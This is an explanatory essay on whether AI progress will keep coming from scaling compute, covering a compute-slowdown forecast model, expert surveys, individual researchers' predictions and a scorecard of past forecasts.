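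The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from being unreliable at adding four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem in a few years. He thinks AI research similarly rewards persistence and the ability to find many easy improvements. The comparison is weakest on compute, because a proof only needs to be checked, which Lean can do with little compute, while a new training method needs an experiment.

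The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are closer to Naam's view. According to Smith, they found that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

### What a compute slowdown would cost

Conversely, Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly, for example because of the lead times for data centres and chip factories.

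In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves only as fast as researchers can run experiments, so its growth is proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If a company's training compute and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth also halves the growth of efficiency, and therefore of the time horizon.

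To test the first step, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in each family share the same methods. Each one per cent increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent, and the relationship was similar in both families. The gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models. The team had inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and called the evidence limited.

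For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which grow at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and then slow. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone two doublings away in 2028 arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. When the team assumed diminishing returns to compute, as the flattening among the largest models suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

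These results depend on the assumption that only experimental compute speeds up the search for methods. This is the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, and it rules out a software feedback loop from the start. The team acknowledges this, and chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

They also tried a version in which labour counts, with a weight of two-thirds and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because the number of human staff grows slowly compared with compute. If AI systems counted as staff, and this labour grew tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the reduction under the same formula would be a little over a quarter. This still assumes σ is 1. If labour and compute are complements, the reduction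 moves back towards a half as labour becomes plentiful.

The forecast dates already look late. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month of about 167 hours is about three and a half doublings more, so even at the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues used, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2028. METR also concluded that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against strict proportionality. It doesn't refute the model, because experimental compute may have grown faster at the same time, and companies don't publish how much they use.

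## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues had to assume how AI research responds to a shortage of compute. Another approach is to ask the people who do the research, as several organisations have done. Well-known researchers have also made predictions, some of them old enough to check.

### Whether scaling will reach general intelligence

In the survey result people quote most often, 76 per cent of those surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can learn and reason as well as people can. The survey was part of a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) assembled 24 experienced researchers, who studied 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They also surveyed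 475 people, of whom 67 per cent worked in academia and 53 per cent in North America, according to The Decoder.

The question set no time frame and didn't cover whether AI would keep improving. Someone who expects ten years of rapid gains before researchers need one new idea would give the same answer as someone who expects progress to stall next month.

The wording also changed as the result spread. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the 76 per cent as doubting the scaling of large language models. The original claim was about current approaches, which also include reinforcement learning and any combination of existing methods. Nobody can tell how many respondents were thinking only of language models when they answered.

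The sample is also a problem because only 19 per cent of respondents, or about 90 people, worked at companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. If everyone answered the question, about 114 people didn't choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", so in principle all the company researchers could be among them. The total is therefore weak evidence of what people who train the largest models think. Those people know the most about unpublished results, though they also gain the most if investors believe that scaling works.

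*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that illustrates how much the wording of a question can affect forecasts. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those it had contacted. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation that well. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but respondents saw a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the group's survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the date for tasks was 2060.

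### What researchers think drives progress

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also estimated how much less AI would have improved over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs, considered separately: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. They thought halving any one of these would have slowed progress, so their answers don't support the idea that compute alone drove it.

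The inputs aren't independent, though. If the cost of computation had fallen only half as far, researchers would have run fewer experiments and probably found fewer algorithms. One respondent might count that loss under computation and another under algorithms, so the answers don't cleanly separate the contribution of each input.

In June and July 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers in the United States what limited their work (*Compute Survey 2022*). CSET's 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, found that respondents were more likely to name talent than compute as the main limit on which projects they took on. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, analysed the same survey and found that respondents were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. The exception was researchers who already used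 a lot of compute, who expected to need more.

More than three-quarters of the researchers surveyed named access to computing power as a reason for revising a project, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*. Researchers may therefore choose which projects to start based on the people available, then limit the size of those projects to fit the chips they can get.

Respondents also chose which of five factors contributed most to AI progress. For the previous ten years, 59 per cent chose compute. For the next ten, 40 per cent did, and more of them expected algorithms to matter most. CSET warned that self-interest might explain part of this shift, since the respondents design algorithms for a living.

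Musser, who led the CSET study, later argued that policy should be tailored to the whole field of AI, "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible for a government that funds universities, but the dispute about scaling is mostly about those few models, and a typical AI researcher in 2022 had never trained anything like one. The heavy users of compute, who were the exception in the survey, are therefore the more relevant group.

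### The AI100 panel

AI100 is a long-running Stanford University study in which a new panel answers the same questions about the state of AI every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12, which included Sara Hooker and published its findings on 10 November.

According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the AI100 panel's first main conclusion is that scaling powered the chief advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that high-quality data is running short and that the compute for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

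The claim about data fits what developers have disclosed, since DeepSeek's use of training text has grown more slowly than forecasters expected. The claim about cost is harder to judge. The panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Yet Anthropic's sales seem to cover its compute. Both can be true for a while if customers pay for AI before they earn anything from it. Longer reasoning also takes compute, so the panel is partly predicting a change in what compute is used for.

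The panel's last conclusion is that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much. Members of the 2021 panel were among those who expected too little progress. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk in which Wooldridge will discuss why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Because a panel writes its conclusions jointly, outsiders can't see how many members had doubts.

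The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives four scenarios for 2030, ranging from progress stopping to progress speeding up dramatically. This range is a fair summary of the uncertainty, but no outcome could prove it wrong. The AI100 panel made a more specific claim, which its successors can check in 2031.

### What individual researchers expect

Ilya Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that the age of scaling was over. At a conference that December, he said pre-training as we know it would end because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put more weight on how poorly models generalise. He said they do well on difficult tests, but when asked to fix a bug they may introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming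 for 10,000 hours and wins contests but has learned little else. He expected current methods to keep improving and earn a lot of money, and a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. His company has much less compute than OpenAI, so he would benefit if ideas mattered more than chips.

Rich Sutton is a surprising sceptic, since he wrote the best-known argument for methods that use more computation. He told Patel in September 2025 that large language models were a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, have no goal against which to judge their answers, and stop learning once people start using them. They use huge amounts of computation but also rely on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly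 addresses his objections by giving a model a goal and feedback during training, but it doesn't help the model go on learning afterwards.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes). A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a large share of the world's text, receives a similar amount at about 3 bytes per token. Critics often reply that most visual data is repetitive and that blind children also learn to reason.

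LeCun's second argument, made in 2023, was that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Current models often succeed after writing far more than 1,000 tokens. By this formula, a model that was right half the time after a million tokens would need an *e* of about 7 in 10 million. The better explanation is that models often correct their mistakes, so the formula is wrong to assume that every error is permanent.

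In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations, that the measures which improved with scale didn't capture genuine comprehension, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would fail at a list of tasks in 2029, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus has argued for combining the two approaches since long before the current models, so his reputation is also at stake.

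Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most optimistic of the group. In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could work alone for days or weeks. He based this mainly on how steadily AI had improved. He has a commercial interest in the prediction, but he has also asked the industry to slow down, which he would have less reason to do if he privately expected a stall. He did so most recently in an essay that thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes as a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

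Toby Ord forecasts an appreciable slowdown from 2027 and expects scaling to matter perhaps half as much from now on. In 2026 he thought developers could increase the compute they use for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, a little more room than he had suggested in 2025. He acknowledges that somebody may find a new way to use compute, which would change the forecast.

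### Keeping score

Most of these people either predicted that progress would stop or say that scaling alone won't be enough to reach general intelligence. Anyone can check the first claim against later models, but the second could be true even if models keep improving for years. The table also includes forecasts of continued gains.

| Date | Forecast | Kind of claim | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
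| January 2022 | LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Scaling is not enough | Wrong about the example; language models could answer it by 2023 |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | Progress will stop | Wrong about progress, but models still make basic errors |
| August 2024 | Epoch AI: the computing power of the AI chips produced will grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year | Continued growth | Right so far, at about 2.5x |
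| October 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 | Continued gains | Not here by his definition, though he allowed for a later date |
| Late 2024 | Press reports: scaling is dead | Progress will stop | Wrong about capability; unsettled for pre-training alone |
| December 2024 | Sutskever: pre-training as we know it will end | Scaling is not enough | Partly right: developers turned to reinforcement learning, but kept pre-training new models |
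| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90 per cent of code within three to six months | Continued gains | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| March 2025 | 76 per cent of AAAI's respondents: scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | Scaling is not enough | Unsettled |
| 2026 | Ord: appreciable slowing from 2027 | Progress will slow | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | AI100 panel: smarter algorithms and smaller models come next | Scaling is not enough | Not yet due |

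The predictions of a stall did worst. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 a year after Marcus's essay to 167 in September 2026. The optimists were right about the direction but sometimes expected advances much too soon. Amodei's prediction about code is the clearest example. The powerful AI he described would also have to work far more independently than today's systems, which Anthropic says still need people's help with research.

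People without a public position to defend have also guessed too low. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on two tests by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the actual best was 50 per cent. They expected 57 per cent on MMLU, and the model Chinchilla scored nearly 68 per cent. These errors are more informative than most because the forecasters gave numbers and a date.

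Their errors don't show that sceptics will always be wrong. Steinhardt's forecasts covered benchmarks, which can overstate progress. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns, and declining* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year. But OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The Decoder's article also reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time. Marcus can fairly cite results like that, though they are evidence that progress is uneven, not that it has hit a wall.

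AI has advanced further in mathematics than almost anyone expected. In *AI #196*, the commentator thezvi reported in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. According to the same post, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus's bet doesn't come due until 2029 and covers arbitrary proofs, which is a harder condition than a single success. But translating proofs into a form a computer can check seems to be the task on his list that AI is closest to doing.

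Sutskever's prediction about pre-training may soon be easier to check. In November, OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity expresses prediction error as *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.91 nats gives a perplexity of 6.8 and a loss of 1.80 gives 6.0. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. If other companies publish theirs, outsiders could see whether pre-training is still producing gains without separating those gains from the effects of reinforcement learning. The figures would be comparable only if every company measured perplexity on the same text and kept that text out of training. A lower perplexity also wouldn't guarantee a better product. In December, thezvi judged GPT-6.2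 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

Ord's forecast will be the hardest to score because he expects METR's time horizons to keep growing partly because companies spend more on each task, and a test that ignores cost won't measure that spending. A fair check in 2027 would compare the best models at the same cost per task as in 2026, and also record how much the highest scores cost.
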